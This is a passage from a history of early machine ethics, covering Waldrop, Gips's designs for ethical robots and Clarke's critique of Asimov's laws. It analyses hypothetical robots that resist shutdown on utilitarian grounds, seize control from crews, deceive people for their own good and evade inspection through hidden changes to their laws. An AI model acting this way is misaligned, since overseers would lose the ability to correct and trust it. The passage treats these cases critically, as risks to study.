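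Hall expected the behaviour of future machines to be partly unforeseeable, because it would result from decisions by many people and ultimately by other machines. A company can pay for harm it did not foresee, but payment does not prevent the harm. Machine ethics tries to prevent it by giving the machine standards that still apply when it does something unexpected. Designers could also give the machine fewer tasks, and *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* leaves room for that. Waldrop's argument makes the first option worth studying, but it does not show that designers should prefer it where a person could reasonably keep making the decision.

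### Explaining ethics to a Martian

Waldrop gave a second reason for machine ethics that would hold even if nobody ever used an ethical machine. He argued that trying to make computers ethical would lead people to re-examine their ideas of right and wrong, just as trying to make computers intelligent had led them to look closely at what intelligence is. He acknowledged that religion and philosophy had prompted this kind of moral re-examination for millennia, but having to explain ourselves to "an entity that knows nothing about us" was new. He therefore called the computer "the proverbial Martian" and a mirror.

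Carbonell's program POLITICS gives some idea of how much explaining this takes. It had to infer that when Congress approves a treaty, its terms come into force, which no human listener would need to be told. Moral instructions also leave things unstated. A senior doctor can tell a junior colleague to give the bed to "whoever needs it most" and expect to be understood. To write the same instruction for a program, the doctor has to decide whether need means being closest to death or having the most to gain from treatment. The doctor may then discover that the hospital has been using both meanings for years.

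Guarini later named these two kinds of motive in *A Brief History of Machine Ethics and Related Work*. The practical motive is to build machines for some use, and the reflexive motive is to understand ethics better by building machines or thinking about how one could. Guarini notes that the same person can have both, as Waldrop did. The Andersons add a more specific reason to expect a fresh view. When people ask how machines should treat them, they are no longer asking how to protect their own position in life, so they may judge more fairly. *Just Another Artifact*, from 1998, traces misplaced hopes and fears about AI to people's inappropriate identification with machines, and proposes that experience with real AI systems could correct their ethical judgement.

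The comparison with a mirror has limits. Spelling out a moral view makes its gaps and contradictions easier to see, but a clear and consistent view may still be a bad one, and the conservative and liberal goals in POLITICS are equally explicit. People may also keep the values they can state precisely and quietly drop the rest. Finally, the exercise works only if the Martian is ignorant. The programs Waldrop knew were ignorant because their makers typed in every rule, but a system trained on enormous amounts of human writing can fill in the gaps itself, so people may never notice what they left unsaid.

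### Whether Waldrop coined the term

Many accounts now state as fact that Waldrop coined "machine ethics". In an older copy of Wikipedia's entry on the subject, the first use of the term only "seems to be" his. The more cautious wording was sensible, because the change does not appear to rest on new evidence.

Michael Anderson credited Hall's *Ethics for Machines* (2000) with introducing the term "machine ethics", according to a report by the philosopher David Gunkel that Harris (2022) relays in *The History of AI Rights Research*. Harris says only that the article "may" be the term's origin. It was not, since Waldrop had used the exact phrase in print, in the same sense, 13 years earlier. Anderson could still have learned it from Hall. When he, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen presented "Towards Machine Ethics" in 2004, they referred to "what has been called *machine ethics*", so they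 evidently did not think the name was new.

It is hard to show that nobody used the phrase "machine ethics" before Waldrop. It combines two common words on the same pattern as "computer ethics" and "business ethics", and anyone could have put them together, especially after Good published "Ethical machines" in 1982. Waldrop's wording slightly suggests that the phrase was new. He wrote that "perhaps what we need" is a theory and practice of machine ethics, which is an odd way to mention a subject that already has a name. He may still have picked up the phrase from one of the researchers he interviewed. It is safest to call Waldrop's the earliest known use in print, since an earlier one could still be found.

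Using the name first is also not the same as founding the field. Guarini says one mark of a new field is that its scholars cite and build on one another's work, and he dates the beginnings of this in machine ethics to around the turn of the century. His short history of machine ethics goes back to Samuel Butler in 1863 but does not mention Waldrop.

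## Gips's ethical robot: turning moral theories into programs

Waldrop left open which ethical concepts a machine should have. In 1991 Gips went through the main answers philosophers had proposed over more than two thousand years and asked what a programmer would need to build each into a robot. Gips was a computer scientist at Boston College, and his main research interest was helping people with severe disabilities use computers.

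### Robots as slaves or as ethical people

Gips rejected Asimov's Three Laws as "laws for slaves" and wanted robots that behave "more like equals, more like ethical people". He did not spell out the objection, but an example can illustrate it. If an owner tells a robot to forge a neighbour's signature on a petition, the forgery injures nobody, at least physically, so the First Law does not forbid it and the Second Law requires the robot to obey. An ethical person would refuse. A broader definition of harm would forbid the forgery, but then nearly everything would depend on what "harm" includes, a problem Clarke examined two years later.

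In Gips's view, the one ethical question people face over and over is "What do I do now?" A moral theory that answered it in every situation could supply a robot's top-level instructions. He considered three kinds of theory. Consequentialism is the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. Deontology is the view that actions can be right or wrong regardless of their consequences. Virtue ethics is the view that ethics is primarily about character, which is formed by practice.

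### A robot that judges by consequences

A consequentialist robot, as Gips describes it, needs four components:

1. a description of the present situation;
2. a way to generate possible actions;
3. a way to predict what situation each action would lead to;
4. an evaluation function, which scores how good a situation is.

The robot predicts the result of each action, scores it, and takes the action with the highest score. Samuel's checkers program chose its moves in much the same way. But a checkers program has the exact position, a short list of legal moves, and rules that determine what each move does. A robot in a kitchen has none of these advantages. This makes prediction hard, but Gips located the specifically ethical part of the design in the evaluation function, which does the scoring.

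The evaluation function can't be completely separated from how the robot describes a situation and which actions it considers. If the robot's description of the kitchen includes the people but not the cat, no evaluation function will stop it from stepping on the cat. A robot that considers only telling a painful truth or a lie will pick one of them, even if declining to answer would be better. Gips also writes as though each action led to a single situation. A real robot would have to consider several possible results and weigh them by their probabilities, as Good had proposed.

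For the evaluation itself, most consequentialists estimate how much good each person would get and add up the amounts. Gips put this in a general form:

∑ wᵢpᵢ

Here pᵢ is the amount of pleasure, happiness or other good that person i would have, and wᵢ is the weight the robot gives that person. The robot multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds the results. In utilitarianism, which Jeremy Bentham proposed in the late 18th century, every person has the same weight, and other weights represent other moral outlooks.

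Suppose Ann must choose between two actions that affect her, Ben and Cal. Action A gives Ann and Ben 10 units of well-being each and Cal 1. Action B gives each of them 6. With equal weights, A scores 10 + 10 + 1 = 21 and B scores 6 + 6 + 6 = 18, so a utilitarian chooses A.

A common objection is that this can be unjust, because it may raise the total at the expense of a few people. One remedy is to give more weight to people who are already badly off. If Cal is badly off and gets a weight of 3, A scores 10 + 10 + 3 = 23 and B scores 6 + 6 + 18 = 30, so B wins.

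| Outlook | Weights for Ann, Ben and Cal | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoism: Ann counts only herself | 1, 0, 0 | 10 | 6 | A |
| Altruism: Ann counts only the others | 0, 1, 1 | 11 | 12 | B |
| Utilitarianism | 1, 1, 1 | 21 | 18 | A |
| Favouring the worse off: Cal counts triple | 1, 1, 3 | 23 | 30 | B |
| Favouring family: Ben is Ann's brother and counts double | 1, 2, 1 | 31 | 24 | A |

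Gips remarks that egoism "eases the calculations, but doesn't make for a pleasant fellow". He suspects that most people give extra weight to those they know, and asks whether the reader would sacrifice a close relative to save two strangers in a distant country. That is evidence of how people behave, but before choosing the weights, a robot's designer still has to decide whether the robot should behave the same way.

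A designer who wants to give the worse off extra weight has to choose an exact number. If Cal's weight is w, A scores 20 + w and B scores 12 + 6w, so the two are equal when w is 1.6. The robot picks A if the weight is 1.5 and B if it is 1.7. No moral theory that Gips discusses is precise enough to determine which weight to use.

A fixed weight can also overcorrect. An action C might give Cal 8 units and the other two nothing. With Cal's weight at 3, C scores 24, so the robot would choose it over A, which scores 23. But C leaves Ann and Ben much worse off than Cal, whose extra weight was supposed to make up for being badly off. To avoid this, the weight would have to fall as Cal's situation improved, and a single number per person can't do that.

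Egoism and altruism are harder to define for a robot, because it is unclear whose interests count as its own. If the robot gives weight only to its owner's interests, it is the perfect servant for a selfish person. If it gives positive weight to everyone's interests but its own, it works for the whole world, which is still rather like being a slave.

### Measuring well-being and deciding who counts

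Gips thought consequentialism had "a tremendous problem of measurement", though it might look like the most "scientific" basis for a robot. Consequentialists disagree about what to measure. Bentham measured pleasure and pain, and others have preferred happiness or well-being. Whatever the measure, the robot must predict it for each person in units it can compare and add.

The result in this example depends on the units. Suppose Cal is reserved and rates everything low, and Cal's figures of 1 and 6 should have been 2 and 12. With equal weights, A then scores 22 and B scores 24, so the utilitarian robot should have chosen B. Doubling Cal's figures has the same effect as doubling Cal's weight. A designer who gets the units wrong has therefore given people unequal weights without meaning to, which illustrates Waldrop's claim that values get into machines unintentionally. Nobody could detect the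 mistake from the robot's choices alone, because a robot designed to give Cal more weight would make the same ones.

The robot also needs to know whom to count as a person. Gips asks about women, strangers, foreigners and people of other races or religions, and then about people in terminal comas, fetuses, whales and robots. The order is effective, and perhaps deliberate, because many societies have answered no to questions near the start of the list that hardly anyone would now think worth asking. A programmer in one of those societies could have given the excluded people a weight of zero without feeling any guilt.

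Leaving someone out can change the result even when the effect on them is fairly small. If action A also causes a dog 4 units of pain, and the dog counts as much as a person, A's total falls from 21 to 17, below B's 18. The formula can't determine whether the dog belongs in the sum, because the robot has to settle that before adding.

### A robot that follows moral rules

Gips's modern example of deontology is the ten moral rules in the philosopher Bernard Gert's *Morality* (1988). Five of them forbid killing people, causing them pain, disabling them, and depriving them of freedom or pleasure. The others forbid deceiving and cheating, and require people to keep promises, obey the law and do their duty. A robot could check each possible action against the list without adding up anyone's happiness. It would still need a great deal of knowledge, because it would have to know every statute to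 obey the law and what its job involves to do its duty.

Rules become a problem when they conflict. Gips imagines a robot that makes a promise and then realises that keeping it might cause someone pain. Suppose a hospital robot has promised a patient her biopsy result as soon as it arrives. The result comes on the morning of her daughter's wedding, and it is bad. Telling her then would cause her pain, but waiting until the evening would break the promise. If she asks whether there is any news, the robot may also have to deceive her to keep waiting.

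Ranking the rules, as Asimov did, doesn't work well here in either order. A robot that always put avoiding pain above keeping promises would break any promise if keeping it would upset anybody. One that ranked promises first would deliver a newspaper as promised rather than help someone lying in agony nearby.

The philosopher W. D. Ross suggested an alternative in 1930, which Gips describes as a common way to deal with such conflicts. Ross treated rules as stating prima facie duties, so the robot ought to keep its promise unless a stronger duty overrides it. Thoughtful people talk about such cases in much the same way, but the programmer still has to say which duty is stronger on the morning of the wedding, and Ross left that to judgement. If the programmer assigns each duty a number and compares totals, the robot is again using a weighted sum, and the weights are just as hard to choose.

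Gert did offer a test for exceptions. A rule holds unless "an impartial rational person" could argue for making the violation "publicly allowed". Anyone who breaks a rule without meeting this test may be liable to punishment. The test is demanding because "publicly allowed" means everyone knows they may break the rule in the same circumstances.

The test counts clearly against withholding the biopsy result. If everyone knew that robots held back bad results on family occasions, a patient who heard nothing on the morning of a wedding would assume the worst. The exception would defeat its own purpose, so an impartial rational person would have good reason not to advocate it.

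Gips thought the test "seems reasonable but tough to implement", and the biopsy case shows some of the reasons. The robot had to predict how patients in general would react to a known policy, which requires the same forecasting of consequences that made the consequentialist design so hard. It also had to describe the exception in the right terms. "Bad news on the day of a wedding", "bad news that can wait" and "any promise that hurts to keep" all fit the case, and the test might allow one and forbid another. Impartial rational people may also disagree. If one could advocate waiting and another could advocate telling her at once, the test permits both, and the robot needs another way to choose.

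Immanuel Kant's system is much shorter. Under the first form of his categorical imperative, people should act only on a principle they could want everyone to follow. This rules out making a promise without intending to keep it, because nobody would believe promises if everyone did so. Gips wondered whether all ten of Gert's rules follow from the imperative. If they do, a robot could in principle work them out from that one instruction, but he expected it to be hard to program too. Allen, Varner and Zinser later examined in more detail the computations that Kant's and Bentham's theories would require.

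Gips also raised the possibility that some conflicts have no solution, because a person has a duty to do something and an equal duty not to do it. Philosophers disagree about whether such dilemmas exist. A program that searched for a permissible action in one would find none, leaving the robot inactive as events continued. Its designer would therefore have to make a moral choice about its fallback, even if that was only to do nothing and call a nurse.

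A related dispute affects how firmly the robot should hold to its rules. Utilitarians sometimes say that rules like Gert's are only shortcuts, which save people from calculating the consequences every time. A robot built on that view would break a rule whenever it had time for the full calculation and found that breaking the rule would have better consequences. Deontologists deny that rules are shortcuts, and Gips points out that the Ten Commandments do not permit adultery when it produces more pleasure than pain. A deontological robot would refuse to lie to a patient even if it had correctly calculated that the lie would leave everyone slightly happier.

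Gips found deontology more promising than consequentialism and could imagine an automated system based on Gert's rules. His view seems right for ordinary situations, where the rules don't conflict and the robot doesn't have to compare anyone's happiness. It is much less clear that the rules make hard cases easier to program.

### A robot that learns good character

The main question in virtue ethics is "What shall I be?" Philosophers have listed different central virtues. Plato named wisdom, courage, temperance and justice, and Aquinas added faith, hope and love to a similar four. Schopenhauer thought benevolence and justice were enough. A programmer could turn any of these lists into instructions such as "act justly", and Gips noticed that modern writers often do something similar. But the instructions are then another set of rules, and they are vague.

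Aristotle's version suggested a different approach, because he held that teachers can pass on intellectual virtues directly, while people acquire moral virtues through practice and habit: "It is by doing just acts that we become just". Gips thought this fitted well with connectionism, the approach to AI that uses neural networks. These are made of many simple connected units, and a training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections until the network gives the right output for each example, without anyone writing down the rule it ends up following. The philosopher Paul Churchland had already described moral knowledge in similar terms in 1989.

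A network that allocated intensive-care beds, for instance, would receive the facts about two patients and choose one. Whenever its choice differed from an experienced doctor's, the training procedure would change the connections slightly. After thousands of cases, its choices might match the doctor's for patients new to both, even when the doctor could not explain the decision. Nobody would have to state in advance how to weigh one duty against another, which was the difficulty that stopped the rule-based robot.

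But the network would learn the doctor's mistakes along with the doctor's good judgement, just as McCulloch's machine learned an opponent's cheating as one of the rules. Aristotle also expected practice to produce a person who chooses just acts for their own sake, whereas training checks only whether the network gave the right answer. Gips noted the resemblance between Aristotle and connectionism without proposing a design, so he didn't have to deal with these problems. Later researchers pursued the idea. Jakob Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, cites several proposals for basing artificial moral agents on virtue ethics and presents a framework for building them.

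Gips suggested another way to learn from good people, perhaps only half seriously. A knowledge engineer could follow Mother Teresa around, ask her why she did what she did, and put her reasoning into an expert system. Others could then inspect her reasons, which a neural network does not readily provide. But this approach depends on her stating her reasons accurately and on the engineer choosing the right person to follow. People would probably disagree about that choice, depending on whether they admire Mother Teresa.

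### Moral saints and advisers

Gips saw that if one of these designs worked, the robot could meet moral demands that few people can. Utilitarianism applies to every moment of the day. Someone about to eat in a restaurant should ask whether the money would do more good feeding starving children, and someone on the way to the cinema should stay at home and pay for vaccinations. Critics object that nobody could live like this, and the philosopher Owen Flanagan required a moral theory to suit "creatures like us". That objection doesn't apply to a robot, which doesn't get tired or want an evening off and so could live as a moral saint.

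Gips imagined a government or a rich philanthropist building thousands of such robots and releasing them to help people. The buyer would plausibly have to be someone like that, because a saintly robot bought by a family would soon leave to serve a worthier cause. A robot that gave no weight to its own interests might even conclude that the best thing it could do was to sell itself and donate the money.

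Gips was not sure that people would like the results, and mentioned the proverb about good intentions and the road to hell. A more specific worry is that robots would act on a mistaken moral theory more consistently than people do. A person whose theory is slightly wrong usually does limited damage, because people compromise, get distracted or listen to friends. Thousands of robots with the same evaluation function would all make the same mistake every time. In the example with Ann, Ben and Cal, every robot that used a weight of 3 would prefer C to A, no matter how many people in Ann's and Ben's position were left with nothing.

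Gips therefore offered a more modest alternative, a machine that advises people on which action would be best and why. An adviser is also easier to build, because the user can describe the situation and list the options, leaving the machine mostly to predict and evaluate. An adviser that used the weighted sum could show Ann that A is better if everyone counts equally, and that B is better if Cal counts more than 1.6 times as much as the others. Ann would then know that she had to decide how much Cal should count. An adviser that used Gert's rules could point out which rules conflicted. A trained network would be a worse adviser because it could not easily explain its answers.

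The adviser still carries some risk, because people may get into the habit of doing whatever it recommends. But it gives them a chance to notice an absurd recommendation before anyone acts on it, which they wouldn't have with saintly robots that act on their own.

### Whether a well-behaved robot is ethical

Gips's essay includes a drawing of a robot before and after it becomes ethical, and he later asks whether the robot could ever earn its halo. He compares the question to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering messages in Chinese by following written instructions. The answers are good, but Searle argued that the person doesn't understand any of them. A robot might likewise keep its promises without understanding what a promise is.

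Gips thought free will was the deeper issue for ethics. Perhaps a creature is ethical only if it chooses its conduct, and a robot that follows a program doesn't choose. But he also asked whether human free will differs in any essential way from a robot's. If human choices result from causes in the brain, it is hard to explain why having causes should disqualify only the robot.

Gips left the question open, and his project can go ahead without an answer. The patient who was promised her biopsy result benefits from a robot that keeps its promise, whether or not it deserves credit. The question would matter more if people wanted to praise or punish robots, or if Gips meant literally that they should be our equals. A robot that merely behaves ethically could be an excellent servant, and the objection to "laws for slaves" would then apply only to what the laws make the robot do.

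### What remained unsolved

Gips called the essay speculative and said it was meant to raise questions. He did not choose among the three kinds of theory or write a program for any of them. He thought that ethical systems which look well worked out on paper are usually not detailed enough to implement. He took up the subject partly because he hoped that trying to program these systems would show people what was missing.

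Gips said almost nothing about what should happen when a robot's ethics turn out to be wrong. Giving up obedience makes this problem harder, because a robot that is an equal rather than a slave may have moral reasons to carry on when told to stop. A utilitarian robot, for example, would have a reason to resist being switched off if it predicted that this would lower the total. Gips did not ask who could correct such a robot, or what would keep it from changing its own weights. The problem would have been far from urgent in 1991, when nobody could build a robot that predicted the effects of its actions at all well.

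Researchers eventually pursued both action-based designs. AAAI (2005), a collection of papers from a symposium on machine ethics, includes one paper describing a "Utilibot", a mobile robot based on utilitarianism, and another proposing to build ethical robots with deontic logic, a formal logic of obligation and permission.

### The companion papers of 1991

Dietrich and Downes (1992), in *The Second International Workshop on Human and Machine Cognition*, report that the workshop where Gips spoke took place on 9–11 May 1991 and was limited to 40 researchers, mainly from computer science, philosophy and psychology. Its theme was "What do androids know, and when do they know it?" Much of the discussion was a dispute among supporters of traditional AI, connectionists, and people who thought that intelligence depends on interaction with the environment. Gips's remark about Aristotle and neural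 networks was therefore relevant to a dispute the audience was already having.

Two other papers at the workshop dealt with ethics, and Gips called them "important first steps in this new field". Jack Adams-Webber and Kenneth Ford presented "A Conscience for Pinocchio", which described the only working system Gips knew of. He said the system drew on "psychological ethics", and the paper's subtitle describes it as a computational model of ethical cognition, so it probably modelled how people make moral judgements. Adams-Webber had previously worked with Vladimir Lefebvre, who published an algebraic model of ethical cognition in 1980, and the new system may well have built on that model.

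Such a program has a different aim from the robots Gips outlined. If people tend to judge strangers too harshly, an accurate model of their judgement should reproduce that bias, but an ethical robot should not. The model could still help a robot predict how people will react, but someone would have to decide which of those reactions the robot should copy.

Gips says only that A. F. Umar Khan's paper, "The Ethics of Autonomous Learning Systems", contained a variety of interesting ideas about designing and implementing ethical systems. The subject was well chosen, because a system that keeps learning by itself may acquire new behaviour after its designers have finished testing it.

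Khan's paper appeared directly after Gips's in the book *Android epistemology* (1995). The book did not include "A Conscience for Pinocchio", although Ford was one of the editors, so its readers could learn of the one working system mainly from a sentence or two in Gips's chapter. Masseling (1998), in *Android Epistemology*, a review for *Mediamatic Magazine*, praised much of the collection but called two contributions, on whether machines are capable of moral consciousness and aesthetic judgement, "slightly substandard". Masseling did not name them, though Gips's or Khan's may have been one. Masseling also complained that the question of how much autonomy to grant machines was getting too little attention.

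Ford, Glymour and Hayes (2006) left both chapters out of *Thinking about android epistemology*, an updated version of the book, and included Joseph Emile Nadeau's "Only androids can be ethical".

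## Clarke on Asimov's laws: whether a set of rules can control a robot

Gips rejected the Three Laws of Robotics because they would make robots slaves. Clarke, writing for people who build computer systems, asked whether the laws would work. A short ranked list of rules is an attractive way to control a machine because anyone can read it and it seems to put human safety first.

### Stories as tests of a design

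Clarke read Asimov's fiction as a *gedankenexperiment*, a thought experiment that works out the consequences of the Three Laws before anyone builds a robot to follow them. Each story applies the laws to a new situation. Clarke grouped the stories by the kind of failure they describe, ignoring literary merit and publication order, and asked whether a real system could fail in the same way.

Engineers do something similar when they list the ways a prototype might go wrong, and Asimov had spent more than forty years writing such cases for one design. But he chose the situations, and his plots needed something to go wrong, so the stories can show that a kind of failure is possible but not how common it would be. He also decided what his robots would do, and he was not always consistent. A story is good evidence only if readers can check that the failure follows from the laws.

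### Who counts as human

The First Law protects human beings, so a robot needs some way to recognise them. In Asimov's novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), the characters realise that the robots' designers can make the law mean whatever they choose. A designer could define "human" by skin colour, height or accent. A robot that recognised only people with the local accent as human could kill a foreigner without breaking any of the laws, and an inspector could not detect the problem by reading them.

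A robot can have a faulty definition of a human by accident. CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* describes a researcher who told the press that a robot met the First Law because it could avoid people. The robot was actually avoiding heat sources, so it would presumably avoid people in a cool laboratory but might run into someone wearing thick insulated clothing.

"Harm" is no easier to define. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics* (2021), the First Law was originally published on its own, in the May 1941 story "Liar!" The robot in that story can read minds, so it knows when the truth will hurt. Because it counts hurt feelings as harm, it tells people whatever they want to hear. Defining harm as physical injury alone would stop the lies, but it would also let a robot torment people psychologically.

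### Judging risks

In Asimov's first robot story, Robbie the robot snatches his young owner Gloria out of the path of a tractor without slowing down, which knocks the breath out of her. The two halves of the First Law conflict, as LaChat had said they could. Robbie chooses the smaller harm, which is clearly right, but the law contains no instruction to do so.

The choice is harder when the harms are uncertain and fall on different people. Suppose a robot is driving a cart whose brakes have failed. If it swerves, there is a 90% chance that it will break one worker's arm. If it keeps going, there is a 1% chance that it will kill another. If a death is 50 times as bad as a broken arm, keeping going is better, because its expected harm is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, compared with 0.9 for swerving. If a death is 100 times as bad, the expected harm of keeping going rises to 1, so the robot should swerve.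 The First Law doesn't provide the ratio. The robot must also estimate the probabilities, and Clarke thought this reliance on judgement underlay all problems of this kind.

In some later stories, robots count lives and may kill one person to save several. This departs from the wording of the law, and it doesn't help with a blackmailer who threatens to kill himself unless the robot breaks a bystander's arm. If the robot gives in, anyone willing to make such a threat can use the robot to hurt people, but if it refuses, it may allow a human being to die through inaction.

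A robot could avoid all these judgements by refusing to do anything that put a person at risk, but then it could hardly drive a cart. Clarke concluded that a useful robot has to judge how far it may breach the laws. People who rely on such a robot therefore rely on its judgement as well as its laws.

### The deadlock in "Runaround"

In "Runaround", two men on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium from a pool. They give the order casually, so it has little force. The pool is dangerous, and this robot has an unusually strong drive to protect itself. It approaches until that drive balances the order, then circles the pool at that distance.

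Asimov gives no figures, so the numbers here are illustrative. Let r be the robot's distance from the pool in metres. Suppose the order pulls the robot in with a constant strength of 4, and the danger pushes it back with a strength of 100/r², which increases as the robot gets closer. The two are equal when:

100/r² = 4, so r² = 25 and r = 5

The robot moves in at 10 metres, where the push is only 1, and backs away at 4 metres, where it is 6.25. It stops approaching at 5 metres, where the push and pull balance. That distance is the same all round the pool, so the robot can circle indefinitely without getting any selenium.

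A stronger order would bring the robot closer to the pool. An order with a strength of 25 would bring it to 2 metres away, but no order would get it all the way there, because in this example the push away from the pool grows without limit as the robot approaches.

A strict ranking of the laws would have prevented the deadlock. Obedience outranks survival, so even a casual order would have sent the robot into the pool. But a strict ranking would also let anyone destroy an expensive robot with a careless remark. Asimov's engineers avoided this by giving the laws adjustable strengths, which made the deadlock possible. In the story, one of the men finally puts himself in danger, and the robot rescues him because the First Law outweighs both the order and the danger to the robot.

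Clarke compares the situation to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves halfway between two equal piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. He suggests that a robot should be able to recognise a deadlock and then either choose arbitrarily or make a small change, such as moving a short distance, and think again. One step would save the donkey by bringing it nearer to one of the piles, but moving would not help the robot on Mercury, because at 4 or 6 metres the same two forces would send it back to 5. That robot would have to pick an option and stick to it, as the robots in one of Asimov's later novels do.

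Deadlocks can also arise within a single law, such as when two people are in equal danger and the robot can save only one. The robot can again resolve the deadlock by choosing arbitrarily. A robot that takes too long to gather information may fail to act at all, which Clarke calls "paralysis by analysis". He also notes that Asimov never seems to have settled whether the laws still apply to a robot that is under orders to wait. If they don't, an intruder could disable a robot guard by telling it to do nothing until called.

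### Checking that a robot follows the laws

Someone who buys a real robot can't assume, as Asimov's readers can, that every robot has the laws in its brain. In the story "Little Lost Robot", work briefly exposes people to fairly harmless radiation, and robots keep "rescuing" them. Officials therefore obtain robots with only half of the First Law. These robots may not injure a human being, but they don't have to prevent harm.

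Removing the robot's duty to prevent harm also weakens the rule against injuring people. A modified robot could let go of a heavy weight above someone's head, because it would know that it was quick enough to catch the weight in time, so letting go would not count as injuring anyone. Once the weight was falling, the robot could decide not to catch it, since it no longer had to prevent harm.

One of these robots then hides among dozens of identical-looking ordinary ones. Watching them work would not reveal it, because both kinds behave the same way until somebody is in danger. Clarke concluded that people need ways to prevent, detect and deal with changes to a robot's laws, including deliberate changes hidden by a programmer. He considered it impossible to test military systems well, because nobody can reproduce in advance everything an enemy might do. Asimov had pointed out that checking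 would become even harder once robots designed and built other robots.

### Losing control and changing values

The First Law outranks the Second, so a robot must sometimes disobey orders. In the story "Reason", a robot on a space station can hold an energy beam steadier than the human crew can. It keeps them out of the control room because a person at the controls would be more likely to cause harm. If the robot's estimate of its skill is correct, it is following the laws perfectly, but the crew have still lost control of the station. They can't regain control by giving orders, because the robot would have the same reason to disobey them.

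Even people who keep control of a robot may be unable to change its values. In Asimov's stories, the manufacturer avoids this problem by leasing its robots and withdrawing each model after at most 25 years. But owners of ordinary software often keep it for as long as it runs, and Clarke thought that modifying an old program was at least ten times as hard as writing a replacement. Values are even harder to change because most of them are not written down in any one place.

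Suppose a hospital wants its program for allocating intensive-care beds to stop favouring younger patients, so a programmer deletes the rule that gives them extra points. The program still ranks patients by the years of life they stand to gain, uses survival figures from trials that left out people over 75, and breaks ties in favour of patients who can go home soonest. All three favour the young, though none is written as a preference about age. The programmer would have to find every such feature to make the change properly.

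Clarke worried that a later society might have trouble changing robots it had inherited with late-twentieth-century values scattered throughout their programs. Asimov's laws protect humans but not animals or life from other planets, for example, and that society might care much more about either. Clarke added that old robots would resist destruction under the Third Law, though by his own reading of the laws, an order to submit would normally override that resistance. The greater difficulty is that a society might depend too heavily on its old robots to scrap them.

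### The Zeroth Law and paternalism

Under a strict reading of the First Law, a robot must protect a person even if doing so endangers everybody else. In *Robots and Empire*, a robot facing a threat to all of humanity concludes that there must be a higher law. This Zeroth Law forbids a robot to injure humanity, or to let it come to harm "through inaction". The First Law then applies only when it doesn't conflict with the Zeroth. The robots devise this law themselves, reasoning that people can already alter the laws by changing definitions, and that perhaps robots can alter them too.

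Another character immediately objects that nobody can point to humanity or see an injury to it, as one can with a person. A robot protecting humanity has to predict what will happen to enormous numbers of people, and a very small risk to so many can outweigh one person's life. Suppose a robot thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that a biologist's research will release a virus that kills eight billion people. The expected number of deaths is 8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000, so a robot that compared expected deaths would kill the biologist if it saw no gentler way to stop the work. People would find it very hard to check whether the chance was really one in a million or one in a hundred billion, and at one in a hundred billion the expected number is only 0.08.

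The zeroth law leads to paternalism. The words "through inaction" oblige a robot to look after humanity's future as well as avoid damaging it, and the robot decides for itself what would damage that future. Obeying orders ranks below this law, so people who disagree can't overrule the robot. Asimov's robots judge themselves more capable than anyone else of handling such problems, and one with telepathic powers influences people's minds for their own good. The laws also permit it to make people forget this, since learning about it would alarm them and alarm is a harm.

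Clarke found the same tendency in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), in which machines that run the world's economy make deliberate mistakes so that people will believe they are still needed. In the later novels, humanity has so few challenges left that it stagnates. Clarke doesn't treat a robot takeover as inevitable under the Zeroth Law. A more modest law could forbid robots to injure humanity without giving them a duty to manage it, but it would also let them stand by during a plague, which is the kind of case that made the Zeroth Law attractive.

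### The extended laws

Clarke noticed that even four laws don't explain how Asimov's robots behave. The robots do routine work without constant orders, for example, and some supervise others. He therefore wrote out the further laws that the stories seem to assume. His list calls a robot that oversees other robots "superordinate".

| Law | What it requires | Gap it fills |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Law | A robot may act only while the laws govern what it does | A damaged robot might keep working after its laws had failed |
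| Law Zero | It must neither injure humanity nor let it come to harm by doing nothing | The original laws put one person's safety above everyone's |
| Law One | It may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm, unless this would violate a higher law | The original First Law had no exception for the sake of humanity |
| Law Two | (a) It must obey human beings; (b) it must obey superordinate robots | A robot overseer had no authority of its own |
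| Law Three | (a) It must protect a superordinate robot; (b) it must protect itself | A robot could have let its overseer be destroyed |
| Law Four | It must perform the duties for which people programmed it | Owners would have had to order every task |
| Procreation Law | It may not take part in designing or making a robot that is not subject to the laws | Robots could have built others without any laws |

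A robot must follow Laws Two, Three and Four only when they don't conflict with a higher law. Law Two ranks orders from humans above orders from robots, and Law Three requires a robot to be ready to sacrifice itself for its overseer.

The additions solve some problems and create others. To follow the Meta-Law, a robot has to check whether its own laws are working, and the part that does the checking might also be faulty. The Procreation Law doesn't define "take part". A robot that works on an assembly line for robots plainly takes part in making them, but it is less clear whether a robot that mines the ore does. Once some robots command others, someone has to decide who oversees the robots at the top. Clarke thought no single robot should have the final word, and suggested checks and balances like those among the branches of a government.

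A murder in one of Asimov's novels would still be possible under the extended laws. A man tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk, then another to serve the milk. Neither robot knows that it is helping to poison anyone. A character in the novel complains that the First Law in practice forbids only harm that the robot knows about. Adding the word "knowingly" would make the law more accurate, but it wouldn't prevent the murder.

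### Whether every set of rules must fail

Clarke concluded that Asimov had disproved his own starting point, and that no set of rules can "reliably constrain the behavior of robots". The second conclusion goes well beyond the Three Laws. A single convincing story can refute the claim that those laws guarantee safety, because a guarantee has no exceptions. But no number of stories about one set of laws can show that every other set would fail too.

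Some of the faults clearly come from Asimov's design. The robot on Mercury got stuck because its engineers had balanced obedience against survival without a rule for breaking ties, and Clarke suggested how to add one. Asimov also wanted ambiguous laws because they gave him plots, whereas engineers who wanted a safe robot would presumably try to write clearer ones.

Clarke's discussion of language supports a more general argument that doesn't depend on fiction. He held that words like "harm" have no fixed meaning apart from their context, so a robot has to interpret them, and what it does will depend on the interpretation. Engineers can avoid this with a narrower rule, such as one that makes a factory robot stop its arm whenever something interrupts a beam of light in front of it. The robot can follow this rule very reliably because it doesn't need to know what a person is, but the rule won't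 protect a worker who reaches over the beam. The engineers can add more beams, but they can only block the routes they have thought of. A broader rule would cover the unforeseen cases, but the robot would have to interpret it.

This is a serious problem for robots that do many kinds of work among the public, but much less so for a machine that does one job inside a fence, where engineers may be able to foresee nearly everything. Clarke's conclusion is therefore quite plausible for the versatile robots Asimov had in mind, but too strong for simple machines in controlled places.

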